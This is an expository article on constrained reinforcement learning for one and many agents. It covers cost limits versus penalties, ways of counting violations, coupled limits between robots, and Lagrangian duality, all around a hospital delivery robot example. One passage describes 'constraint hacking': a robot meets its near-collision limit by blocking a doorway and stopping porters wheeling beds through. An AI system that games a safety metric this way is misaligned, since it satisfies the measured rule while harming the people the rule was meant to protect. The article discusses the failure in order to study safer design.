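# Constrained reinforcement learning as a route to safe behaviour in systems of one and many agents

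## Rewards, costs and limits: the basic model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which counts unsafe events or measures unsafe amounts, and a limit on how much cost the designer will accept. The agent has to collect as much reward as it can without going over the limit. Researchers have proposed the method for robots, self-driving cars, medical treatment and the fine-tuning of language models. Work on single agents is well advanced, but work on several agents that share a limit is newer and has more open problems. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as high performance within safety constraints "during training and deployment".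 An algorithm can meet the constraints in deployment even if it broke them during training.

### One robot

A robot that carries parcels through a hospital illustrates the basic model. At each time step, the robot is in a state, which includes its position, the parcel's destination and the positions of people nearby. It takes an action, such as moving forward, turning or pausing, and enters a new state. The probability of each possible new state depends only on the current state and the action, which is what "Markov" refers to in the names below. The designer sets a reward of 10 points for a delivered parcel and −0.1 for each second on the way. One run from the loading bay to the ward is an episode, and the total reward in an episode is the return.

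The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. It is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each possible action. The policy starts out close to random, and the learning algorithm runs many episodes and shifts probability towards the actions that led to higher returns. The robot starts without the building's transition probabilities, so it can only learn what an action leads to by trying it or from records of earlier trials.

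Many papers discount the return by multiplying a reward that comes t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Papers often discount costs in the same way, so a collision at step 100 also counts for about 37% as much as one at the start. This might be reasonable for money but is odd for collisions, so it is worth checking whether a reported cost is discounted.

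Now suppose that the quickest way to the ward, 20 seconds, leads through a crowded waiting room, where the robot has four near-collisions per run. A service corridor takes 60 seconds and is empty. The returns are 8 and 4, so a robot that learns from reward alone will settle on the waiting room. The designer could subtract points for each near-collision, but she would have to guess how many seconds a near-collision is worth; with a separate cost she can state the tolerable number directly. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process:

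$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost and d is the limit, which papers also call the budget or threshold. 𝔼 is the average over all the randomness in the starting state, the robot's choices and the building's response. A model can have several costs, such as one for near-collisions and one for battery use, each with its own limit. A policy that stays within every limit is called feasible.

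Suppose the limit is one near-collision per run, with no discounting. Always taking the corridor is feasible and returns 4. A robot that chooses at random, taking the waiting room with probability 1/4 and the corridor otherwise, has an average cost of exactly 1 and an average return of 5, the highest of any feasible mixture of the two routes. As Kushwaha and colleagues recount, Eitan Altman established that a model with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state but may need to randomise in this way.

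Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the usual reference for the one-agent model. It covers a single controller with several aims at once, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. If the problem is small and the controller knows the transition probabilities, it can compute the best feasible policy by linear programming before it acts. A robot that learns by trial and error cannot do this. It learns which actions lead to near-collisions partly by having them, and this is the basic reason why agents break limits during training.

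### A second robot at the crossing

Let a second robot work in the same hospital, and let the two routes meet at a crossing too narrow for both. Each robot can go or wait. The collision cost for one time step is then:

| | Second robot goes | Second robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| First robot goes | 1 | 0 |
| First robot waits | 0 | 0 |

This cost depends on the pair of actions, called the joint action, and cannot be split into a part for each robot. If it were the sum of two such parts, both diagonals of the table would have the same total, but one adds up to 1 and the other to 0. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, make the same point with cars at a road intersection and call such limits coupled constraints.

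Because of the coupling, whether one robot's policy is safe depends on what the other robot does. Suppose the first robot goes with probability p and the second, independently, with probability q, so that they collide with probability pq, and let the limit be 0.1. If the second robot goes one time in five, the first can go up to half the time. If the second always goes, the first can go at most one time in ten. A first robot that keeps p at 0.5 would then exceed the limit fivefold, even though its own policy has not changed.

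A Markov game is the model for several agents in one environment. At each step every agent chooses an action, all at the same moment; the joint action fixes the reward of each agent and the probabilities of the next state. The constrained Markov game adds costs and limits. For each agent i, given the policies of all the others (written π₋ᵢ), the problem is

$$\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}\Big[\sum_{t} r_i(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}\Big[\sum_{t} c_j(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)\Big]\le d_j\ \text{ for every cost } j$$

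The sums run over an episode of fixed length. Both the reward and the cost contain the actions of all n agents.

When agents have different rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for everyone, so theorists look for an equilibrium. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that satisfies the limits and from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while still satisfying them. In a fully cooperative game, all agents share one reward, and the problem closely resembles a constrained Markov decision process with one large action. But robots without a shared signal can only follow a product policy, in which each robot randomises independently. If both robots go half the time, they collide in a quarter of all steps, whereas a traffic light would let each of them go half the time without collisions.

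Shimkin's *Stochastic Games with Average Cost Constraints* (1994) put limits on a player's average costs and analysed the case in which only one of two opponents has constraints. In a 2000 paper, Altman and Adam Shwartz developed the theory of constrained Markov games. They allowed different players to have different types of cost and gave conditions under which an equilibrium exists, but like Shimkin they did not study learning.

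Learning is harder in a game because each robot's environment changes whenever the other robot's policy does. Zhan, Lee and Yang (2022), in *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent*, contrast this with a central controller that decides for everyone and so faces an ordinary one-agent problem. They also write that systems whose agents act on local information are easier to build and scale up, need less communication and are more robust to adversaries. Centralised training with decentralised execution is a compromise between the two approaches. During training, a single program uses the observations and actions of all the robots to improve each robot's policy. Afterwards, each robot acts only on its own observations.

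### Two meanings of "utility"

Readers of this literature will meet the word "utility" in two senses, and the difference is more than one of notation.

In the first sense, a utility is a cost with the sign reversed. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) gives the agent a reward function and a utility function, both with values between 0 and 1 at every step, and constrains the expected total utility. Suppose the delivery robot earns one unit of utility for each step on which it keeps a metre away from people, and its expected total over 100 steps must be at least 95. This is equivalent to charging a cost of one for each step on which it comes too close, with a limit of 5 on the expected total. The name "auxiliary utility" fits this use because the utility is a second quantity, beside the reward, that has to stay above a floor.

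In the second sense, a utility is a function that the designer applies to the total of a whole episode before taking the average. *Regret-optimal policies in absorbing semi-Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (Kadota, Kurano and Yasuda, 2006) sets bounds on the expected values of such functions of total reward and elapsed time. *Fixed-point equations solving Risk-sensitive MDP with constraint* (2022) keeps the expected exponential of the total cost below a bound B. For example, one robot might have exactly two near-collisions in every run, while another has none in half its runs and four in the other half. Both average two, but the expected exponential is about 7.4 for the first and about 27.8 for the second, so only the first satisfies a bound of 10.

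The second kind of utility makes learning harder because the right action depends on the history as well as the current state. A robot that has used up its allowance halfway through a run, for example, should be more careful than one in the same place that has used none. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this dependence on history as the reason earlier work on such constraints offered no clear practical method.

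### Forms a limit can take

The limit in the formula for the constrained Markov decision process is only one option. In 2024 Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, counted seven common forms, and there are others outside their list. For most purposes four families are enough:

- Average: the expected total cost of an episode must be at most d.
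- Tail: a measure of the bad outcomes, such as the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, must be at most d.
- Probability: the chance that an episode goes wrong, for instance that the robot ever enters an unsafe state, must be at most some small number.
- Every step: the cost of each single step must stay within a threshold, with probability one.

The robot that chooses at random between the two routes shows how much these limits differ. It meets an average limit of one near-collision per run, but a quarter of its runs have more than one, and the worst 5% have four each. To meet a rule of no near-collisions at any step, it would have to avoid the waiting room entirely.

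The same gap appears in trained policies. In an experiment in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, the policy with a limit on average cost had a mean cost slightly below the budget, but it often exceeded the budget in individual episodes and sometimes incurred more than twice the permitted cost. A variant that penalised only the cost above the budget exceeded it by almost nothing on average. Tail limits can also use other measures. *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2020) replaces the expectation with coherent risk measures, a family that can give bad outcomes extra weight.

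Limits at every step suit cases where a single breach is enough to cause harm. Kushwaha and colleagues mention the torque in a robot's joints, the distance between vehicles and the altitude of a drone. The threshold can vary, as a speed limit does along a road. Wachi and colleagues also describe a strict form for whole episodes, in which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability one. Both this form and the every-step form with probability one are hard limits, whereas single episodes may exceed an average limit.

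### How to count violations

A violation is cost above the limit, but papers add up violations in different ways, so the same training run can exceed the limit under one total and satisfy it under another. Suppose the delivery robot trains for ten episodes of 100 steps each, with a limit of one near-collision per episode. It has 4, 3 and 2 near-collisions in the first three episodes and none in the other seven. After training, the designer tests the final policy on new episodes, where it averages 0.4 near-collisions per episode.

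| Measure | What it adds up | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Final-policy cost | Average cost per episode after training, set against the limit | 0.4, within the limit |
| Signed cumulative violation | Cost minus limit, over all training episodes | −1 |
| Excess-only cumulative violation | Cost minus limit, only for episodes above the limit | 6 |
| Cost rate | Total training cost divided by the number of environment steps | 0.009 |
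| Share of episodes with a violation | Training episodes above the limit, divided by all training episodes | 30% |

By the signed measure, this robot has no net violation, because seven episodes under the limit offset three over it. That may be acceptable if the cost is energy, since savings in one episode can make up for excess use in another. It makes little sense for near-collisions with people, where the excess-only sum is the better guide. The cost rate has another weakness. It doesn't include the limit, and it falls if the designer lets a safe policy train for longer, so it is useful mainly for comparing algorithms over the same number of steps. Theoretical papers usually use the expected cost of each episode's policy in these sums, while experimenters have to use the costs they observe.

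The final-policy cost does not measure harm during training, when a robot that learns among people could do much of its harm. Wachi and colleagues distinguish safety during training from safety afterwards in their table of algorithms. They list 18 algorithms that learn under an average limit by interacting with their environment. Six of these have a theoretical guarantee of safety once learning has converged, and only one of the six, DOPE, also has a guarantee that covers training.

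## Why limit a separate cost instead of penalising it in the reward

Instead of using a separate cost, the designer of the delivery robot could subtract a fixed number of points, w, from the reward for each near-collision and train the robot on reward alone. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), writing at OpenAI, argued against this approach in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without unacceptable accidents, but did not favour a particular algorithm. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from task performance, and that constraints suit safety because engineers already make systems safe by keeping them away from hazards. With the paper they released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that report reward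 and cost as separate signals.

### Finding the right weight

Ray and colleagues first argue that no formula turns a desired level of safety into a penalty weight that the designer could check before training. If the weight is too low, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. They cite three papers from 2017 and 2018 in which such problems occurred.

In the hospital, the waiting room route has a return of 8 and four near-collisions, so with the penalty it is worth 8 − 4w. The corridor is worth 4. The robot therefore chooses the waiting room if w is below 1 and the corridor if w is above 1. To calculate this threshold, the designer needs the travel times and near-collision counts of both routes, which is much of what the robot was supposed to learn. If building work then lengthens the corridor trip to 100 seconds, the corridor's return falls to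 0 and the threshold rises to w = 2. A robot with a weight of 1.5 would go back to the waiting room and have four near-collisions per run. The designer would not need to change a limit of one near-collision per run because of the building work.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that came with the paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

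Even with careful tuning, no fixed weight singles out the policy the designer wants in the hospital. At w = 1 both routes are worth 4, and so is every mixture of them, so nothing in the reward makes the robot pick the mixture with exactly one near-collision per run. Csaba Szepesvári gives the general reason in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020): an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, but a constrained problem may require randomising.

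*ReLOAD* (2023), a paper on algorithms for constrained problems, calls the opposite belief the "scalarization fallacy", but says a single reward does nearly as well when the limit is close to the lowest or highest value that any policy can reach. For example, if the limit is zero near-collisions, any weight above 1 also sends the robot down the corridor. This part of the argument is therefore weakest for the strictest safety rules. Szepesvári adds that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomised policies, because they raise questions of accountability and explanation. A hospital might prefer to send the robot down the corridor every time rather than tell an injured visitor that a random number sent it through the waiting room.

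The fullest recent defence of constraints, *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), is about deep learning in general. It gives a small example in which no fixed penalty weight produces the right answer. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x ≈ 0.52. Minimising cos x + c·sin x instead gives x = π/2 for any weight c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for any c above 1, which performs worse than the limit requires. At c = 1 the two ends tie, and x ≈ 0.52 is still not a minimum. This happens because the problem is non-convex, as problems with neural networks usually are, and a designer cannot check whether a problem has this fault without first solving the constrained version.

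They also measured how hard the penalty weight is to tune. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With a multiplier that adapts during training, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid reached the target, and accuracy there was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. They concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight. In a second task, which required a network to do without half of its parameters, finding the weight took seven full training runs. These are supervised learning tasks, where a run with a poor weight wastes only computing time. When a robot trains among people, such a run can also cause near-collisions, so the tuning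 problem is probably worse there.

A designer can penalise only the cost above the limit, instead of putting a fixed weight on the whole cost. Ramirez and colleagues exempt methods of this type from their criticism. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, usually needs an infinitely large weight to match the constrained problem exactly. Under further assumptions, a finite weight can be enough for certain penalties with a kink at the limit. In practice the weights tend to be large or specific to the problem, which makes training noisier and can make the agent too cautious.

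*RLVP* (2026) defends penalties inside the reward, provided that the designer penalises only what the agent does, never what it omits, and keeps the reward for the outcome as the main signal. In its experiments, agents trained on the penalty alone ended with no task success on any run, because doing nothing avoids every penalty. The full method combined the penalty with credit for compliant behaviour, demonstrations of it and a gradual change of weights over training. It reached high task success with almost no violations. This is good evidence that penalties can work, but a method with four parts also supports the complaint that penalties are hard to set up.

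### Training, saturation and transfer

The second argument of Ray and colleagues concerns training. A fixed penalty weight may make a safe policy the best one, but it places no requirement on the policies the agent follows while learning. They write that constraints solve both this problem and the first, provided the agent also explores within the constraints. A limit gives the designer a standard for judging training, but the survey by Wachi and colleagues showed that few algorithms are guaranteed to meet it before they converge.

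Their third argument is that safety requirements usually saturate, meaning that beyond some point a further fall in the cost no longer makes the system safer in any useful way. A threshold can mark this point, whereas a weight rewards every further reduction equally. The argument fits some costs well. For example, a robot that passes people at two metres is hardly safer than one that passes at one and a half. It fits counts of harmful events badly, because preventing each additional injury is still an improvement. Safety Gym's costs are by default counts of unsafe contacts, so a limit above zero on them marks what the designer will tolerate, not the point where harm stops.

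Ray and colleagues offer the argument about transfer only as a conjecture. A reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another, but the rule "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They therefore expect safety rules to be easier to teach and to transfer between tasks if the rules are separate from the reward. They also conjecture that agents will satisfy such rules more robustly. Their only support is the general observation that learning tends to need less data when it exploits the structure of a problem.

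Later experiments have tested a related claim, that a learned cost can transfer from one body to another. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) learned a cost from feedback on a simple simulated robot, then used it without new feedback to train a four-legged robot on the same task. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 40, the four-legged robot had an average cost of 37.3 and a return of 1.20, compared with 40.9 and 1.45 when trained with the true cost function. Each figure averages only three runs, and the spread is wide. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) transferred a learned cost from a simulated ant to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point robot. This led to fewer violations than using costs learned by the other methods it tested. These results are weaker evidence for the conjecture, which is about transfer from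 one task to another.

### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues also answer a critique from researchers on alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. The critique is that constraints move the alignment problem without solving it. Rewards that look correct can lead to behaviour nobody wanted. A constrained agent usually needs a correct cost as well as a correct reward, and a mistake in the cost can make it unsafe.

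They reply that constraints are compatible with the usual remedy. Researchers already learn reward functions from human judgements and demonstrations, and they can learn costs with the same techniques. This idea has since grown into a field called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the field's task as using records of experts' behaviour to infer the unstated constraints they follow. The two approaches can therefore work together, but the critics' main point still holds, because the agent's safety now depends on the learned cost.

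A limit on a cost doesn't restrict harms that the cost leaves out. Suppose the robot learns to stop in a doorway until everyone has passed. It has no near-collisions, but it blocks porters wheeling beds through. The Stanford CS221 lecture slides *aligning rl systems* call this kind of failure "constraint hacking". Human data help only if the people judging the robot see the blocked beds and object to them. A penalty on near-collisions would have the same gap, so this objection doesn't favour either method.

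Errors in a learned cost are harder to judge. Demonstrations are ambiguous, because an expert who never enters a room may be obeying a rule or may have no reason to go there. Maximising reward also pushes the agent towards any place where the learned cost is too low. Suppose the learned cost misses half of the near-collisions in the waiting room. A limit of one measured near-collision now allows two real ones. A penalty weight of 1.5, which used to keep the robot in the corridor, now lets it take the waiting room every time, with four real near-collisions. A weight of 3 would still keep it in the corridor. Under the limit, real near-collisions increase with the error, while the penalty either still keeps the robot out of the waiting room or stops doing so entirely. A designer who can accept a large safety margin may therefore be better off with the penalty.

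A related weakness is that the agent's estimate of future reward can be wrong in unfamiliar states. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the reasons why a penalty of −100 may not prevent a collision. An estimate of future cost can also be wrong in those states, so separating cost from reward does not solve this problem.

Someone also has to choose the limit, and Safety Gym leaves this to the human designer. Ramirez and colleagues see this as an advantage because a limit has the same units as the cost and anyone can check whether the system meets it. A developer who raises the limit visibly changes the requirement, but could describe lowering a penalty weight as tuning. *SB-TRPO* (2025) instead objects that limits above zero mix the statement of the problem with a setting of the algorithm, which makes training brittle. It sets the limit at zero for the final policy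 and assumes that training happens in simulation, where violations do no harm. This removes the arbitrary number but makes it more likely that no useful policy, or no policy at all, can meet the limit.

If visitors walk up to the robot twice per run even when it stands still, no policy can meet a limit of one near-collision. In a small problem with known probabilities and a single cost, the designer can check for this in advance by minimising the cost alone and comparing the result with the limit. Szepesvári explains that the check is NP-hard when there are several costs and only deterministic policies are allowed, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. During training, the usual sign that the limit can't be met is a multiplier that keeps growing, which Ramirez and colleagues recommend as a diagnostic. As the multiplier grows, the reward counts for less, and training approaches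 the penalty-only case in which the agents in *RLVP* stopped doing their task. A fixed weight would keep the robot delivering but give no warning that the limit can't be met. The better choice depends on whether the hospital prefers unsafe deliveries or no deliveries.

### How different is multi-objective learning?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning also keeps several signals separate, but tries to improve every one. It looks for the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot do better on one signal without doing worse on another. In the hospital example, the front is the line of mixtures between the corridor and the waiting room, along which each extra near-collision adds one point of return. Setting a limit on near-collisions selects one policy from this line.

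In multi-objective terms, a constraint is one way to choose a point on the Pareto front. Ramirez and colleagues point out that this is known in multi-objective optimisation as the ε-constraint method, and that it can reach every trade-off on the front. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) treats both problems in one framework, turning the constrained problem into a game in which an opponent always picks the requirement that the policy meets worst. Ray and colleagues call the two fields closely related and accept that their case for separate signals supports both. They prefer constraints because of saturation, for which the multi-objective model has no standard equivalent.

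The practical difference is mostly in when someone chooses the trade-off between reward and safety. A designer who has the whole front can see how much reward she would give up for safety before choosing, though she may have to train many policies to get that front. An outside body, such as the hospital's safety board, can set a limit beforehand without knowing how much reward it will sacrifice. If the designer instead fixes the weights in advance and adds up the signals, she is using a penalty again. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states that this version is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with one summed reward. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) acknowledges studies in which such sums were competitive, but warns that they may fall short when constraints are critical to safety.

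The two approaches can also be combined. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first restricts the agent to safe policies, then trades off the remaining objectives among them. Its formula can find every optimal trade-off (the Pareto front), while a weighted sum may miss some. The delivery robot, for example, would trade speed against battery use only among policies that keep near-collisions within the limit.

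This comparison reflects an older dispute about whether a single reward can express every goal. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, argue for using multiple objectives. According to the meta-review of *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020), designers can typically build constraints into the reward but often find it much easier to state them directly. However, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that a class of problems that includes constrained ones cannot be formulated with a reward function that stays the same over time.

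Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace the conflict to the axioms of rational choice. One of these, independence, requires that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. The delivery robot's limit violates this axiom. Under a limit of one near-collision, the designer prefers the corridor to the waiting room because the waiting room exceeds the limit. But if the robot takes the corridor on seven runs out of eight in any case, she prefers the waiting room for the eighth, because the average is then half a near-collision, which is within the limit, and the return rises to 4.5.

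One can conclude either that a single reward is too limited to express safety requirements, or that the limit expresses an odd preference, in which near-collisions don't matter while their total stays below the limit and no reward can justify exceeding it. The second conclusion is somewhat persuasive for events that harm people. A designer who thinks each near-collision is equally bad, whatever the total, needs a penalty weight and has to work out its value. Ramirez and colleagues likewise recommend penalties or multi-objective methods for preferences, and constraints only for non-negotiable requirements.

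### Harms that no agent causes alone

The 2019 paper considers a single agent. Surveys of AI safety still often do the same. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists constraints and budgets separately from an agent's goals but leaves the formal treatment of several learning agents outside its scope. Having several agents adds another reason to keep the cost separate. Suppose two teams of engineers each train one robot alone at the hospital's narrow crossing, where a collision requires two robots. No collisions happen during training, so a penalty for them never changes either robot's reward, and each robot learns always to go. They then collide at every step when both are in the building.

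A designer who trains both robots together could penalise collisions in both rewards. Suppose each robot earns 1 point for going and loses 2 points for a collision. Going then has a positive expected reward for either robot as long as the other goes less than half the time. In one stable outcome, one robot always goes and the other always waits, so they never collide. In another, each goes half the time, and they collide in a quarter of all steps. The same penalty can therefore lead to a collision rate of 0 or 25%, so its weight does not determine the level of safety, even if the designer knows everything about the crossing. A shared limit of 10% caps the collision rate directly and rules out the second outcome.

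The limit sets how many collisions the hospital accepts in total, but not which robot gives way. The robots could meet the 10% limit if the first always went and the second went one time in ten, or if each went about 32% of the time. If the shared reward counts attempts to cross, the first arrangement scores much higher, with 1.1 attempts per step against 0.63, but the ward that depends on the second robot gets few deliveries. To prevent this, the hospital would have to add a separate requirement, such as a minimum share of crossings for each robot. The limit also doesn't specify which robot should change its behaviour when collisions exceed 10%, or how two robots that see only their own surroundings can tell that this has happened.

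## Theory for one agent: how a constraint shapes the policy

A learning algorithm improves a policy by raising a single number, so it must combine the reward and the limit on cost into that number. Most methods for one agent subtract a weighted cost from the reward, as a fixed penalty does, but they adjust the weight while the agent learns.

### A price on cost

The price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. If J_r(π) is the expected return of a policy π, J_c(π) its expected cost and d the limit, the Lagrangian is

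$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The objective subtracts λ for each unit of cost and adds λd, which doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Finding the best policy for a given λ is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc, and any existing algorithm can work on it.

Suppose a robot chooses once per episode between a safe action, with reward 1 and cost 0, and a fast action, with reward 3 and cost 1. The limit on average cost is 0.25. If the robot takes the fast action with probability p, its average reward is 1 + 2p and its average cost is p. The best policy within the limit therefore has p = 0.25 and an average reward of 1.5.

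With a multiplier below 2, the fast action is worth more than the safe one, so the robot should always take it. With a multiplier above 2, the robot should never take the fast action. At exactly 2, both actions are worth 1 after subtracting the multiplier times the cost, so every value of p is equally good. No fixed multiplier makes p = 0.25 the only optimal choice, just as no fixed penalty weight made the right mixture of routes the only optimal choice in the hospital.

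The primal-dual loop starts from some multiplier and repeats two steps. The agent improves its policy for the reward r − λc, and the algorithm then measures the new policy's cost and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret a high final multiplier as a sign that the agent is giving up a lot of reward to keep that cost down.

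### Why the duality gap is zero

Every multiplier λ gives a ceiling on the return of any policy whose cost is within the limit d. The Lagrangian of such a policy is at least as large as its return, so the largest Lagrangian over all policies is a ceiling on that return. In the example, this ceiling is 3 − 0.75λ for multipliers below 2 and 1 + 0.25λ above. It is lowest at λ = 2, where it equals 1.5, the return of the best policy within the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest ceiling and the best achievable return, and here it is zero.

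This would fail if the robot could not randomise. The best policy within the limit would then be to take the safe action, for a reward of 1, but the lowest ceiling the multipliers give would still be 1.5, which is 0.5 more than any permitted policy can earn.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for one agent if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). A limit of zero on a count of accidents fails Slater's condition, since no policy can have fewer than zero accidents. The theorem then doesn't apply, but linear programming theory shows that the gap is still zero in problems with finitely many states and actions.

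The result is not obvious, because the return is not a concave function of the policy, and Lagrange multipliers usually leave a duality gap for such functions. Suppose a robot has to turn the same way at two consecutive junctions to reach a ward. A policy that always turns left and a policy that always turns right both always arrive. A policy halfway between them, which tosses a coin at each junction, arrives only half the time.

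Paternain and colleagues avoid the problem by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action:

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\big[P_0(s,a)+\gamma P_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 P_2(s,a)+\dots\big]$$

Here P_t(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a there. With this measure, both the return and the cost are simple weighted sums:

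$$J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

The measure must also be one that the environment allows, so the time spent in a state must match the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere. This condition is linear too, so the whole problem becomes the linear programme that a controller can solve in advance for small, fully known problems. The controller then recovers the policy by dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for state s. The formulas in the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues are missing the factor 1/(1 − γ), which makes the limit a hundred times too loose when γ = 0.99.

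The average of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Averaging the measures of the two junction policies gives one in which half the runs go left twice and half go right twice. The matching policy tosses a coin at the first junction and repeats the same turn at the second, so it always arrives. It can repeat the turn because the first turn determines which second junction it reaches.

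The proof uses this to show that the best return is a concave function of the cost limit. Mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits equally gives a policy whose cost and return are the averages of theirs. The best return at the midpoint of the two limits is therefore at least the average of the best returns at either end. A standard theorem of convex analysis then implies that the duality gap is zero. The argument needs a controller that can carry out any such mixture, which robots that randomise independently cannot always do.

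In the two-action example, the curve is the straight line 1 + 2d, and its slope of 2 is the multiplier, so raising the permitted cost by 0.01 adds 0.02 of reward. Without randomisation, the best return would stay at 1 until the limit reached 1 and then jump to 3. Optimising with multipliers would still give the value on the straight line, which explains the gap of half a point.

Representing the policy with a neural network adds another small gap. If the network can match any policy to within an error ε in every state, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by an amount proportional to ε/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 multiplies ε by 100. They admit that many networks do not meet this condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell-shaped distribution over actions. Such a network could not mix a low and a high speed without often choosing speeds in between.

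They also tested the theory in a small grid world, where an agent can reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one. The gap effectively vanished when the algorithm computed the exact best policy for each multiplier. It shrank more slowly when the algorithm took a single learning step per round, and it was larger when the policy had to treat large blocks of the grid alike.

### A loop that never settles

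A gap of zero means that the right multiplier gives the right value. It doesn't mean that the loop finds the right policy. Let the robot in the two-action example choose the best policy for the current multiplier in every round, with a step size of 1 and a starting multiplier of 0.1:

| Round | Multiplier | Action | Cost | Cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | fast | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0.85 | fast | 1 | +0.75 |
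| 3 | 1.60 | fast | 1 | +0.75 |
| 4 | 2.35 | safe | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 2.10 | safe | 0 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 1.85 | fast | 1 | +0.75 |
| 7 | 2.60 | safe | 0 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 2.35 | safe | 0 | −0.25 |

The first three rounds break the limit. From the fourth round on, the multiplier cycles forever through 2.35, 2.10, 1.85 and 2.60, and every fourth round runs a policy with four times the permitted cost. Over each cycle the average cost is exactly 0.25 and the average reward is exactly 1.5, so the loop solves the problem on average. But no round produces the policy with p = 0.25. If training stops after round 6, the robot always takes the fast action, whereas stopping one round later leaves a robot that never takes it.

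After 1,000 rounds the signed cumulative violation is only 2, but the excess-only total is 189 and keeps growing.

A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 2, but it doesn't remove the cycle, and the robot still takes the fast action in one round out of four. With a step size of 0.1, the robot also breaks the limit in each of the first 26 rounds, instead of only the first three. This matters because earlier proofs that the loop converges relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

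The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues is compatible with all this because it concerns the ceiling, which stays between about 1.53 and 1.65 during the cycle, close to the true value of 1.5. Two years later, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by the same four researchers (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), stated that such loops do not in general converge to an optimal policy.

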